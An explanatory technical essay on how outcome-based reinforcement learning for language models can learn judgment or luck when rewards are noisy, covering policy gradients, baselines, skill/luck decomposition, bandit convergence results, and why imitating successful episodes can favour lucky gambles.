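# When outcome-based reinforcement learning learns good judgment and when it learns luck

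## Learning from results, and the part luck plays in them

Outcome-based reinforcement learning trains a decision-maker, now usually a large language model, by rewarding it for how its decisions turn out, without grading its reasoning. The model makes a forecast or writes an advertisement, and once the result is known, a training algorithm makes the decisions that came before good results more likely and those that came before bad results less likely. Developers of language models have used this training most in mathematics and programming, where a checker can confirm an answer at once and the same answer always gets the same mark. But how voters or customers behave depends partly on luck, so a careless forecast can turn out better than a careful one.

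Several groups now train models on uncertain results like these. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used ten thousand settled questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on real events, and called the outcomes "very noisy (and delayed)". Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a forecasting model that searches the web before it answers. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that writes advertising text and learns from a score based on how past advertisements performed. In each case, the trainer hopes the model will learn good judgment, but there is some risk that it will learn whatever happened to work. Telling the two apart requires a few definitions and about a page of algebra.

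### One forecast, one sale

A *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the policy is the network, which assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt. The model answers by drawing a reply at random according to those probabilities. An *episode* is one run from a starting situation to a final result, and the *return* is the total reward collected in it. An *outcome reward* is a single score for the final result, not for the steps leading to it.

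Engineers can treat each token (a word or a piece of one) as a separate action, or the whole reply as one action. In *REINFORCE*, a newsletter guide to these methods, Wolfe considers the whole-reply view a good fit when only outcome rewards exist. The episode is then one action followed by one score, so the return equals the outcome reward.

In the forecasting system of Turtel and colleagues, an episode opens with a prompt that contains a yes-or-no question and news headlines from before the forecast date. The model reasons in text and ends with a probability $\hat p$. Later the event happens ($y=1$) or does not ($y=0$), and the reward is

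$$R = -(\hat p - y)^2,$$

the negative of what forecasters call the Brier score. Zero is perfect and −1 is the worst possible. The rule is *strictly proper*, which means that a forecaster earns the best average score by stating the true probability, and by nothing else.

The better forecast earns a higher score on average, but not every time. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and forecasts are scored by negative squared error. A forecast of 0.70 earns −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it does not, for an average of −0.21. An overconfident forecast of 0.95 earns −0.0025 if the event happens and about −0.90 if it does not, for an average of about −0.27. The overconfident forecast therefore scores higher 70% of the time, despite its lower average.

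A sale works the same way. In *Marrying Pricing and Advertising with LLMs* (Barro, Stradi and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes an advertisement, a separate model of demand helps to choose a price, and one buyer either accepts or declines. The reward is the revenue, which is the price if the buyer accepts and zero otherwise. Prices run from 0 to 1, so an offer at 0.5 that 60% of buyers would accept earns 0.3 on average, but each buyer brings in either 0.5 or nothing. The seller also doesn't find out what the same buyer would have done with a different advertisement or a lower price.

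### From a result to an update

Training means adjusting the policy's parameters, written $\theta$, so that expected return goes up. Take a single decision first. Let $\pi_\theta(a \mid x)$ be the probability that the policy picks action $a$ in situation $x$, and let $Q(x,a)$ be the average return that follows. The expected return in that situation is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid x)\, Q(x,a).$$

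Only $\pi_\theta$ depends on $\theta$, since changing the model's weights does not change the odds that a given advertisement sells. So the gradient, the direction in which expected return rises fastest, is $\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid x)\, Q(x,a)$. We can't compute this sum directly, because we don't know $Q$ and there are too many possible replies to try them all.

The way out is an identity from elementary calculus. The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the thing inside divided by the thing itself, so $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. Substituting gives

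$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid x)\, Q(x,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x) \,\big].$$

The sum is now an average over actions drawn from the policy, called the *policy gradient*. A trainer can therefore estimate it by letting the policy act, recording the return $R$, and multiplying $R$ by $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)$, the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more likely. Cho (2025), in *Machine Learning*, derives this one-step form and then considers random rewards, where using a single observed reward in place of its average adds variance to the estimate.

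Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, carries the same steps through for episodes with many actions. The probability of a whole episode is a long product, in which some factors are the policy's probabilities and the others are the environment's. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms contain no $\theta$, so they vanish from the gradient, and what remains is

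$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big],$$

where $s_t$ is the situation, or *state*, at step $t$. This cancellation makes the method practical, because the trainer needs no theory of how buyers or voters behave. It also has a cost. The world's odds have dropped out of the formula, but they are still at work inside $R$, and nothing in the update separates their contribution from the policy's.

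Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the classic update rule of this kind. After each episode, change the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a small positive step size and $b$ is a *baseline*, a reference score for the return. The update makes the action more likely if the return exceeds the baseline and less likely if it falls short. Williams named the rule REINFORCE, for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The characteristic eligibility is the gradient of the log-probability.

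Williams's main theorem is that, with a common step size $\alpha$, the average update equals $\alpha$ times the true gradient. The estimate is therefore *unbiased*, meaning that it is correct on average over all possible samples, though any one estimate may be far off. The average is taken over the situation that comes up, the action the network draws, and the reward the environment returns. Williams assumed that the probabilities governing the situations and rewards stay fixed over time, and he warned that a run of updates can still settle on the inferior action. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the gradient as "easy to write down, but hard to estimate with low variance".

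Subtracting $b$ looks like tampering with the reward, but it leaves the average update unchanged. The proof takes two lines:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)\big] = b \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x) = b \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid x)$$

$$= b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Probabilities add up to one whatever $\theta$ is, so their sum has zero gradient. The baseline can vary with the situation but not with the action, because a baseline that varied with the action could not be moved outside the sum. Williams rules out a baseline computed from the current reward for the same reason. Barro and colleagues meet this condition by comparing the revenue from each advertisement with the average revenue that their demand model predicts for the other advertisements in the batch. The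 purpose of a baseline is to reduce noise, though it does not remove all of it.

A natural choice of baseline is $V(x)$, the average return of the policy's own behavior in situation $x$. Comparing an action's expected return with it gives the *advantage*,

$$A(x,a) = Q(x,a) - V(x),$$

which is how much better the action is, in expected return, than the policy's average action in the same situation. Advantages average to zero over the policy's own choices, so one action can have a positive advantage only if another has a negative one. Papers on language models often use the word for $R - b$ as well, computed from a single *rollout*, one sampled attempt at a task. That number is only an estimate of the advantage, and it includes whatever luck the attempt had.

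### Nature's moves

*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) gives an exact definition of the luck in a return and introduces it with a lottery. Two people each buy a ticket and choose their favorite numbers, and one of them wins a million dollars. The winner's choice led to the prize in the sense that other numbers would have lost. But both choices had the same expected value before the draw, so the difference in what the two players won came entirely from the draw.

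Pan and Schölkopf treat the randomness of the environment as the moves of a second, imaginary player called nature. The agent chooses an action; then nature chooses the next state, according to fixed odds. Nature's move has an advantage too, built just like the agent's. It is the value of the state that came up minus the average value of the states that might have come up:

$$B(s,a,s') = V(s') - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s,a\big].$$

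Now consider one step of an episode, with reward $r$. The agent's advantage is $A(s,a) = r + \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a] - V(s)$, and adding $B$ replaces the average next state with the actual one:

$$A(s,a) + B(s,a,s') = r + V(s') - V(s).$$

Add this up over all the steps. Each state's value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except for the starting state's, so everything else cancels and the total reward remains. Rearranged,

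$$R = V(s_0) + \sum_t A(s_t,a_t) + \sum_t B(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

The return equals the starting value, plus the effects of the agent's actions (skill), plus the effects of nature's moves (luck). Pan and Schölkopf also apply a discount factor to later rewards, which is unnecessary when episodes have a definite end. The term "skill" is based on an argument in *Direct Advantage Estimation* (2021), an earlier paper by Pan, Schölkopf and two colleagues, that the advantage measures an action's causal effect on the expected return.

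In this set-up, the reward is a fixed function of state and action, so the lottery draw must enter as a change of state. It moves each player to "holding a winning ticket" or "holding a losing ticket", and the payout then follows with certainty. Suppose one ticket in ten million wins $1 million, leaving aside the ticket price for now. The starting value is the average payout, ten cents. The skill term is zero for both players because every set of numbers has the same expected payout. The luck term is +$999,999.90 for the winner and −$0.10 for the loser.

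Skill plays a part once the ticket costs $2 and players may keep their money instead. Buying is then worth −$1.90 on average and not buying is worth zero. For someone who buys half the time, the starting value is −$0.95, so buying has an advantage of −$0.95. Buying is a mistake whether the ticket wins or loses, but a REINFORCE update computed from the winner's return of $999,998 pushes the policy strongly toward buying.

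If the environment has no randomness, every $B$ is zero. This is true for language models that train on mathematics problems, because the text so far and the next token completely determine the next state, and the checker is consistent. Scores still differ between rollouts, but only because the policy samples different tokens. Forecasting and advertising episodes work the same way up to the last token, but then the score also depends on a random event in the environment, which often affects it more than any other step in the episode.

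What counts as nature's move depends on what the state contains. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the information the model has when it makes its prediction. A merger that two boards have already agreed to in private is therefore still a matter of chance for the model if nothing in the prompt hints at it.

Some evidence suggests that separating the two terms helps in practice. Pan and Schölkopf trained agents on five simplified Atari games, reusing stored play from older versions of the policy. Estimating $B$ made little difference in the games without randomness but clearly improved scores in the games with it. Because $B$ compares the chance outcome that occurred with those that could have occurred, they also had to train a model of the probabilities of those outcomes. Ten million frames of play provide plenty of data for such a model, far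 more than the single result of an election.

In a test environment from *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026), the agent chooses between skill and luck. Its first move leads either to a branch where its last action decides the reward or to one where a coin flip does. The skill branch is worth twice as much if the agent finishes it correctly, but agents trained with methods that cannot carry credit back across the episode's 100 steps end up choosing the coin flip.

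### A 60% option and a 50% option

A much smaller case is enough for most questions about luck. A seller repeatedly chooses between the same two ways of presenting an offer. The sound option leads to a sale 60% of the time and the unsound one 50%. A sale counts as 1 and no sale as 0, so the *gap*, the difference in expected return between the better and the worse decision, is 0.1.

If we try each option once, on separate buyers, the sound option does better when it sells and the unsound one fails, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. The unsound option does better with a probability of 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. They tie the other 50% of the time. So when one option does better, it is the unsound one two times in five.

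Results from real advertising may be no easier to interpret. The scoring model in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* picked the better performer from pairs of unseen advertisements about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of its errors may be due to weak prediction rather than luck, but we can't tell how many from this figure alone.

Suppose the seller's policy picks each option half the time. The starting value is then 0.55, and the advantage is +0.05 for the sound option and −0.05 for the unsound one. Williams works out the REINFORCE update for this kind of two-way choice, with one adjustable weight $w$ and a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$ of picking one option, here the sound one. The gradient of the log-probability is $1-p$ after a sound choice and $-p$ after an unsound one. With no baseline, the four possible episodes come out as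 follows.

| Choice and result | How often | Starting value | Skill | Luck | Return | Change in $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, sale | 30% | 0.55 | +0.05 | +0.40 | 1 | +0.5α |
| Sound, no sale | 20% | 0.55 | +0.05 | −0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsound, sale | 25% | 0.55 | −0.05 | +0.50 | 1 | −0.5α |
| Unsound, no sale | 25% | 0.55 | −0.05 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Weighted by how often each episode occurs, the average change in $w$ is 0.15α − 0.125α = 0.025α, toward the sound option, as the theorem implies. Subtracting a baseline of 0.55 would change every individual step but not this average. Without the baseline, each step is either zero or twenty times the size of the average, and a quarter of all episodes move the weight the wrong way. The skill column varies far less than the luck column, and skill accounts for only 0.0025 of the total variance in returns of 0.2475, or about 1%.

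*Learning judgment* means raising the probability of decisions with higher expected return, which for this seller means pushing $p$ up. *Learning luck* means raising the probability of decisions that happened to turn out well, such as the unsound option after a good week. The same update rule does both. Over endless episodes, the luck would average out and leave only the gap in expected return between the two options, but a real training run stops long before that. Both definitions are based on expected return, not the quality of the argument behind a choice, so the seller with judgment in this sense is the one who prefers the 60% option for a silly reason, not the one who reasons carefully to the 50% option.

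## What an unbiased gradient does and does not promise

Williams's theorem is about a single update, averaged over everything that could happen in the episode. An unbiased gradient doesn't guarantee that a particular training run will end at a good policy, or that the policy will choose well in each situation rather than only on average. The seller from the last section can get updates that are correct on average at every step and still end up making the 50% offer to everyone. A seller who learns to make the better offer to most buyers may still make the worse one to a minority.

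### How much one update helps

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, start from a standard inequality for the effect of one update on expected return. Let $g$ be the gradient estimate from the sampled episode, and suppose that $J$ has no sharp bends, so that its gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance in parameter space. An update of $\alpha g$ then satisfies

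$$J(\theta + \alpha g) \;\ge\; J(\theta) + \alpha\, \nabla J \cdot g - \tfrac{L}{2}\alpha^2 \lVert g \rVert^2.$$

Now average over the episodes that might have occurred. Because the estimate is unbiased, $\nabla J \cdot g$ averages to $\lVert \nabla J \rVert^2$, and $\lVert g \rVert^2$ averages to $\lVert \nabla J \rVert^2$ plus the variance of $g$:

$$\mathbb{E}[J(\theta_{t+1})] - J(\theta_t) \;\ge\; \Big(\alpha - \frac{L\alpha^2}{2}\Big)\lVert \nabla J \rVert^2 - \frac{L\alpha^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}[g].$$

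The $\alpha \lVert \nabla J \rVert^2$ part is the gain from moving uphill. The $L$ term in the bracket allows for overshooting, which can happen even with a perfect gradient. The last term is the reduction due to noise. Doubling the step size doubles the gain but quadruples this reduction, so a small enough step always helps on average unless the gradient is zero.

For the seller with one weight $w$, expected return is $J = 0.5 + 0.1p$. At $p = 0.5$ the squared gradient is 0.000625, and the variance without a baseline is about 0.137, over 200 times as large. Because the curvature is so small ($L \approx 0.0096$), the inequality still guarantees improvement on average for any step size below 0.94. However, the best step size, about 0.47, is only guaranteed to improve the return by at least 0.00015 sales per episode on average, out of a possible 0.05. The limit on the step size also falls as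 the policy becomes more certain, to 0.20 at $p = 0.95$ and 0.04 at $p = 0.99$, because the squared gradient shrinks faster than the noise.

This is a lower bound on the average improvement from the current policy. It doesn't account for how the episodes that push the seller's weight the wrong way affect later episodes.

### A policy that picks its own evidence

Reinforcement learning is usually *on-policy*, meaning that the trainer samples each episode from the current policy. A bad update therefore changes what the policy tries next and so what it can learn from. By contrast, when a network learns to label photographs, a bad update makes its next guess worse but does not change the next photograph. Chung and colleagues describe the effect in reinforcement learning as a vicious cycle and demonstrate it in a minimal problem.

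The problem is a *bandit*, a repeated choice among options with fixed odds (the name comes from slot machines). One option always pays 1 and the other always pays 0. The policy has a single weight $w$, as the seller's does, and picks the better option with probability $p$. Chung and colleagues train it with *natural policy gradient*, a variant that measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, not its raw parameters. With two options, this means dividing the ordinary update by $p(1-p)$. They set the baseline to −1, and the possible updates are then

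$$\Delta w = \begin{cases} +\,2\alpha/p & \text{after the better option (probability } p),\\ -\,\alpha/(1-p) & \text{after the worse option (probability } 1-p).\end{cases}$$

The average update is $2\alpha - \alpha = +\alpha$, which points toward the better option and is the same size for every value of $p$. Yet out of 100 runs of 200 steps each, 5% settled on the worse option at the smallest of three step sizes, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

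The problem comes from the baseline of −1. The worse option's reward of 0 is above it, so each time the policy picks that option, the update makes it more likely. The better option earns a larger increase, but only when the policy picks it. At $p = 0.01$, one such pick would add $200\alpha$ to the weight and probably rescue the run, but it happens only once in a hundred tries, and every other pick makes it rarer. With a step size of 0.5 and a policy that starts at even odds, the chance that the first pick is the worse option is 50%. As long as the policy keeps picking the worse option, the chance that it does so again rises to 73%, then 84%, 91%, 94% and so on. These chances approach 100% so quickly that their product, which is the probability that the policy picks the worse option forever, never falls below about 24%.

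There is no luck here in Pan and Schölkopf's sense, because all the randomness comes from the policy's own sampling. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) describes a second way learning can go wrong when rewards are also random. A good action becomes less likely if its reward happens to fall below the baseline, and a bad action becomes more likely if its reward happens to land above it.

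### When less noise makes things worse

The variance of the natural gradient in this example is $(2-p)^2/(p(1-p))$, which is 9 at even odds and 400 at $p = 0.01$. It has no upper limit, so the usual convergence proofs, which assume one, do not apply. In the two-option case, a baseline with less variance fixes the problem. A baseline of $1-p$ makes both updates exactly $+\alpha$, with no variance, and any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 also makes both updates positive.

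Chung and colleagues then add a third option. The rewards are 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy initially picks the best option only 0.6% of the time, the middle one 12% and the worst one 88%. For natural policy gradient, the minimum-variance baseline is an average of the rewards, with each option weighted by one over its probability. Suppose the policy later picks the middle option 90% of the time and each of the others 5%. The baseline is then about 0.51. The middle option's reward of 0.7 is higher, so every pick of the middle option makes that option more likely. Chung and colleagues prove that, with positive probability, the policy converges to always picking it.

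The paper also proves that training with a different baseline, which has higher variance, reaches the best option with probability 1. This baseline can be any value between the two highest rewards, such as 0.85. With 0.85 subtracted, the middle option scores −0.15 and the worst scores −0.85, so picking either one makes it less likely. Only the best option scores above zero, so every update raises its probability, however noisy the updates are. But to set this baseline, the trainer must already know roughly what the two highest rewards are.

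The same paper separates the effect of noise from that of the baseline's level by moving the minimum-variance baseline up and down by equal amounts, which gives equal variance. Some of the fifteen plotted runs ended on the middle option when the baseline was 0.5 lower, but none did when it was 0.5 higher, though learning could then be slower. The paper calls the behavior with the lower baseline *committal*, because the policy quickly becomes nearly certain of whatever it has been doing. In a larger test, an agent had to walk through rooms with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 to reach one worth 1. When its baseline was 1 below the minimum-variance level, it settled on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit.

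A more practical baseline is the policy's own expected return. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* proves that natural policy gradient with this baseline reaches the best option with probability 1, even with random rewards. The baseline helps because picking a below-average option now makes that option less likely on average. Lower variance can't explain the result, since the variance is unbounded with or without the baseline. But the theorem uses the exact expected return, which a trainer can only estimate, and a step size that depends on the true average reward of the option just picked, which the trainer is trying to learn.

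### How fast a policy commits

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turn the idea of commitment into a number. Imagine that the policy picks the same action $a$ at every step, and let $\pi_t(a)$ be its probability after $t$ picks. The *committal rate* measures how quickly the probability of doing anything else disappears:

$$\kappa(a) = \sup\Big\{c \ge 0 : \limsup_{t\to\infty}\; t^{\,c}\,\big[1-\pi_t(a)\big] < \infty\Big\}.$$

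If the remaining probability shrinks like $1/t^2$, the rate is 2. If it shrinks exponentially, the rate is infinite.

A run can get trapped on an inferior action $a$ if that action's committal rate exceeds 1. The chance of picking $a$ forever is the infinite product $\pi_1(a)\,\pi_2(a)\,\pi_3(a)\cdots$, which is above zero exactly when the terms $1-\pi_t(a)$ have a finite sum. The sum is finite if the terms shrink like $1/t^2$, but infinite if they shrink like $1/t$. A rate of at most 1 for every inferior action is therefore necessary to guarantee success, but it is not sufficient, since a policy that never updates has a rate of zero and learns nothing.

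Ordinary policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1, which is the threshold. With two options and no baseline, let $z$ be the weight in favor of the option the policy keeps picking, and $\pi$ the probability of picking it. When that option gives a reward of $R$, the update adds $\alpha R(1-\pi)$ to $z$. Once the policy is nearly certain, $1-\pi$ is about $e^{-z}$, so each pick raises $e^z$ by about $\alpha R$. After $t$ picks, $e^z$ is near $\alpha R t$, and the other option's probability is near $1/(\alpha R t)$. Natural policy gradient divides out the shrinking factor $1-\pi$, so $z$ grows by at least $\alpha R$ with every pick and the rate is infinite. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $R = 1$, a hundred picks in a row leave the other option with about a 2% chance under the ordinary update and less than one in a billion billion under the natural one.

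The ordinary update avoids the trap because its steps shrink as the policy concentrates on one action. Mei and colleagues prove that, without information from outside the samples about which actions are good, an algorithm can either reach the best action with certainty, at a rate no better than $1/t$, or converge faster with some chance of failure. They point out that Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for training language models, is based on natural policy gradient, and suggest that this trade-off is one reason practical results vary so much between random seeds.

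Mei and colleagues' remedy is to run the fast method several times and keep the best result. If each run failed 22% of the time, four independent runs would all fail about 0.2% of the time. But they assume rewards without noise, so the trainer can easily tell which run did best. When results depend on luck, the trainer has to compare noisy scores and may choose a run that scored well by chance.

### Certain success, eventually

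With random rewards, the older theory guaranteed only that policy gradient approaches a *stationary point*, where the gradient is zero. This guarantee is very weak because a stationary point can be a bad policy. The seller's gradient, $0.1\,p(1-p)$, is zero at $p = 1$ but also at $p = 0$, where the seller always makes the worse offer.

Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, proved that the ordinary method does reach the best option with probability 1, using a constant step size. Their policy is a *softmax*, which gives each option its own parameter and a probability proportional to the exponential of that parameter. They showed that as the policy approaches certainty, both the noise and the curvature of $J$ shrink along with the gradient, so the steps don't need to keep getting smaller, as the inequality above seemed to require.

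The fixed step is very small, though. With $K$ options, rewards between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, and a smallest gap $\Delta$ between any two options, it is $\Delta^2/(40\,K^{3/2}R_{\max}^3)$. For the seller's two options, this is about 0.00009. Following only the average update, the seller would need roughly 750,000 episodes to raise the sound option from 50% to 90%. Learning can be slower still when the best option starts with a low probability. Mei and colleagues prove that in some problems the expected loss stays near its initial level for a time inversely proportional to that probability. In their simulations with ten options, starting the best one at 2% or 3% produced long plateaus. Using the average past reward as a baseline made these runs slower, because that average was close to the inferior option's reward and so left little reward for switching.

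*Small steps no more* (2025) removes the limit on the step size by proving that the same method reaches the best option with probability 1 at any constant step size, provided that no two options have equal average rewards. As the derivation of the committal rate suggests, no option's probability can approach 1 fast enough to shut out all the others, so the policy keeps picking at least two options forever. Over an unlimited run, the better option's steady advantage outgrows the accumulated noise.

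The same paper tests the theorem in finite runs. The bandit had four options with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4 and little noise, and each run lasted a million steps. At step sizes of 1 and 10, all ten runs converged quickly. At 100, one run in ten was still far from the best option at the end, and at 1,000, three in ten were. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because every stuck run may recover with more steps, but the guarantee would not have helped a trainer who had only a million outcomes.

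### What the same theorem looks like after 20,000 episodes

In *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025) measure how often finite runs fail. They judge a run by its *regret*, the total reward it loses compared with always picking the best option. For two options, they prove that regret grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes if the step size is somewhat below the gap. If the step size is somewhat above the gap, regret can grow much faster, as a power of the number of episodes.

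Their test case is close to the seller's problem. Each result is +1 or −1, and the two options average 0.1 and 0. They made 10,000 independent runs at each of four step sizes and counted how many did worse overall than picking at random.

| Step size | After 5,000 episodes | After 10,000 | After 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 7.6% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
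| 0.5 | 19.9% | 17.6% | 15.5% |

The values in every row fall over time, as the limit theorem requires. In the bottom row, they fall so slowly that about one run in six is still worse than random after 20,000 episodes. All the runs in the table used unbiased gradients and would eventually reach the better option.

Averaging over runs hides this. In a second experiment, with ten options, the final regrets formed two clusters. Most runs had found the best option and lost little after that, while others, up to 30% at the largest step size, had hardly tried it. Few runs fell in between, so the average regret describes almost none of them. Someone who trains a single model could end up with a run from either cluster.

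When there are more than two candidates, some good and some bad, even a step size near the gap can be too large. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, studies a continuous-time version of the algorithm on a problem with two nearly equal good options and many very poor ones. At first both good options gain probability at the expense of the poor ones. But unless the step size is about the square of the gap or smaller (0.01 for a gap of 0.1), noise effectively picks between them before the algorithm can tell which is better. By the time the poor options are gone, one good option has nearly all the probability, and it may be the wrong one about half the time. A language model choosing between two plausible arguments, among countless nonsensical replies, looks more like this problem than like a choice between two offers.

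Some guarantees also hold for finite runs. Lattimore's *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) gives one for separate episodes when the step size is below a small multiple of the squared gap, and *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) gives a logarithmic bound for small steps in the continuous-time model. However, the trainer rarely knows the gap. For two options, Baudry and colleagues suggest a step size of $\sqrt{\ln T / T}$ when the number of episodes $T$ is known in advance, which is about 0.022 for 20,000 episodes. This keeps the worst-case regret to roughly the square root of $T$, but the trainer still cannot detect a small gap in a short run.

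### The hot stove

In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, the organizational researchers Denrell and March (2001) described a similar trap in people well before these theorems. They called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never again sit on a hot one, or on a cold one either. People repeat what went well and avoid what went badly. They therefore keep choosing an option that looks better than it is, and further results correct the impression, but they stop choosing one that looks worse than it is and never find out. Denrell and March argued that this biases learners against options that are risky or new.

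This effect can make the seller abandon the sound offer permanently. Suppose the seller tries each offer on one buyer and then always uses the one with the higher average so far. There is a 20% chance that the unsound offer sells and the sound one fails. The sound offer's average is then 0. The unsound offer's average starts at 1 and drifts toward 0.5 but never reaches 0, so the seller never tries the sound offer again.

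The limit theorems hold for a softmax policy because it never gives any option zero probability. In a finite run, though, a very small probability may have the same effect as zero. Baudry and colleagues prove their result about large step sizes by constructing a case where this happens. The better option pays +1 or −1 and all the others pay exactly 0, so only the better option's results change the parameters. An early streak of −1s can push its probability below $1/(2T)$, after which there is at least an even chance that the policy doesn't pick it again in the $T$ episodes of the run. With larger steps, a shorter streak is enough. In Chung's two-option failure, the better option gives no bad results, but the worse option's rewards reinforce it too much.

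In both cases the solution is to keep trying options that currently look bad. Chung and colleagues show that natural policy gradient reaches the best option with any bounded baseline if a separate sampling rule keeps every option's probability from falling as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$ and the update corrects for the difference between that rule and the policy. For the seller, this means continuing to make some offers that seem inferior and accepting the lost sales.

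### Good on average, wrong for some

These bandits each have only one situation. A real policy faces many, and $J$ averages over them, weighted by how often they occur. Suppose that nine buyers in ten respond to the two offers as before, but for the tenth the odds are reversed, so the first offer sells 50% of the time and the second 60%. If the policy can't tell the buyers apart, the first offer is better by 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.08 on average. Even with an unbiased gradient, a perfectly trained policy will make that offer to everyone, including the one buyer in ten for whom it is worse.

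If the policy can recognize the minority and has a separate weight for them, it can learn both answers, but the minority's weight gets only a tenth of the updates and is more likely to be stuck when training ends. In a neural network, the two groups also share most of their weights, so updates from the majority can shift the choices made for the minority. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the guarantee for any constant step size to a simple form of sharing, in which options have features in common, but only if the features meet certain conditions.

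For problems with many situations, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* assumes that training has a positive probability of starting in each one. A forecaster who learns from settled questions cannot meet that condition, because next year's questions are not among them. Even when the condition holds and the gradients are exact, ordinary softmax policy gradient can take exponentially longer as the number of situations grows, as Mei and colleagues noted in 2021.

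## Why copying the winners can teach luck

The learning rules so far all estimate how expected return changes with the policy's parameters. Another family of methods instead trains the policy to imitate episodes that went well. This is ordinary supervised learning, which tends to be more stable and easier to tune than reinforcement learning. But when results depend on luck, some of these methods favor the worse decision, no matter how much data the trainer has.

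### Two ways to copy

Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, start from the idea that any episode is a perfect example of how to get the return it got. An episode that earned 3 shows how to earn 3, even if 10 was possible. Their procedure repeats four steps:

1. Choose a target return and let the policy act with that target as an extra input.
2. Label each action with the return that actually followed, whatever the target was.
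3. Train the network to predict the action from the situation and the label.
4. Move the targets toward the highest returns in the data.

Decision Transformer (2021) applies the same idea to a fixed set of recorded episodes. In this method, called *return-conditioned learning*, the user enters a high return after training, and the network produces the actions that usually went with that return in the data.

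*Filtered imitation* is simpler. The trainer samples many attempts from the current model, keeps those that meet a criterion, such as a correct answer or a score in the top few percent, and fine-tunes the model to reproduce them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, calls this a core part of how developers now train language models and gives Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 as examples.

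### A sure 1 or a possible 5

Suppose a safe option always returns 1, while a gamble returns 5 one time in ten and otherwise 0. The gamble returns 0.5 on average, half as much as the safe option. In a typical 100 episodes, a policy that picks each option half the time will produce 50 episodes that return 1, 45 that return 0 and five that return 5. All five of the best episodes are gambles. If the trainer keeps only those, the model learns to gamble every time, and its average return drops from 0.75 to 0.5. A return-conditioned model with a target of 5 also gambles every time.

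Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use Bayes' rule to work out what such a model learns from unlimited data. If $\beta$ is the policy that collected the episodes and $g$ is the target return, the model picks action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s,a)}{P(g \mid s)}.$$

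The numerator is the chance of getting exactly $g$ after the action, not the average return. For a target of 5, this chance is 0.1 for the gamble and zero for the safe option, so the gamble gets all the probability. The losing gambles have no effect because they have a different label.

More data can't fix this error. In a million episodes, about 50,000 would return 5, and the agent would have gambled in every one of them. The trainer would know precisely which action precedes a return of 5, but would need to know which action has the higher average return.

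Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, built a gambling environment that shows the same problem with a modest target. One action always pays 1, and the other two are gambles that lose on average. One of the gambles also pays 1 half the time, but its average is −2.5. The recorded policy picks each action a third of the time, so among the episodes that returned 1, two-thirds took the sure payment and one-third gambled. A model conditioned on a return of 1 copies these proportions, and its average return is

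$$\tfrac{2}{3}(1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-2.5) \approx -0.17,$$

even with infinite data. In their experiment, Decision Transformer averaged about −0.02 with its best target, although a return of 1 was available every time. They also trained on a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random. Increasing the data from 5% to 100% of five million frames did not improve the return-conditioned model.

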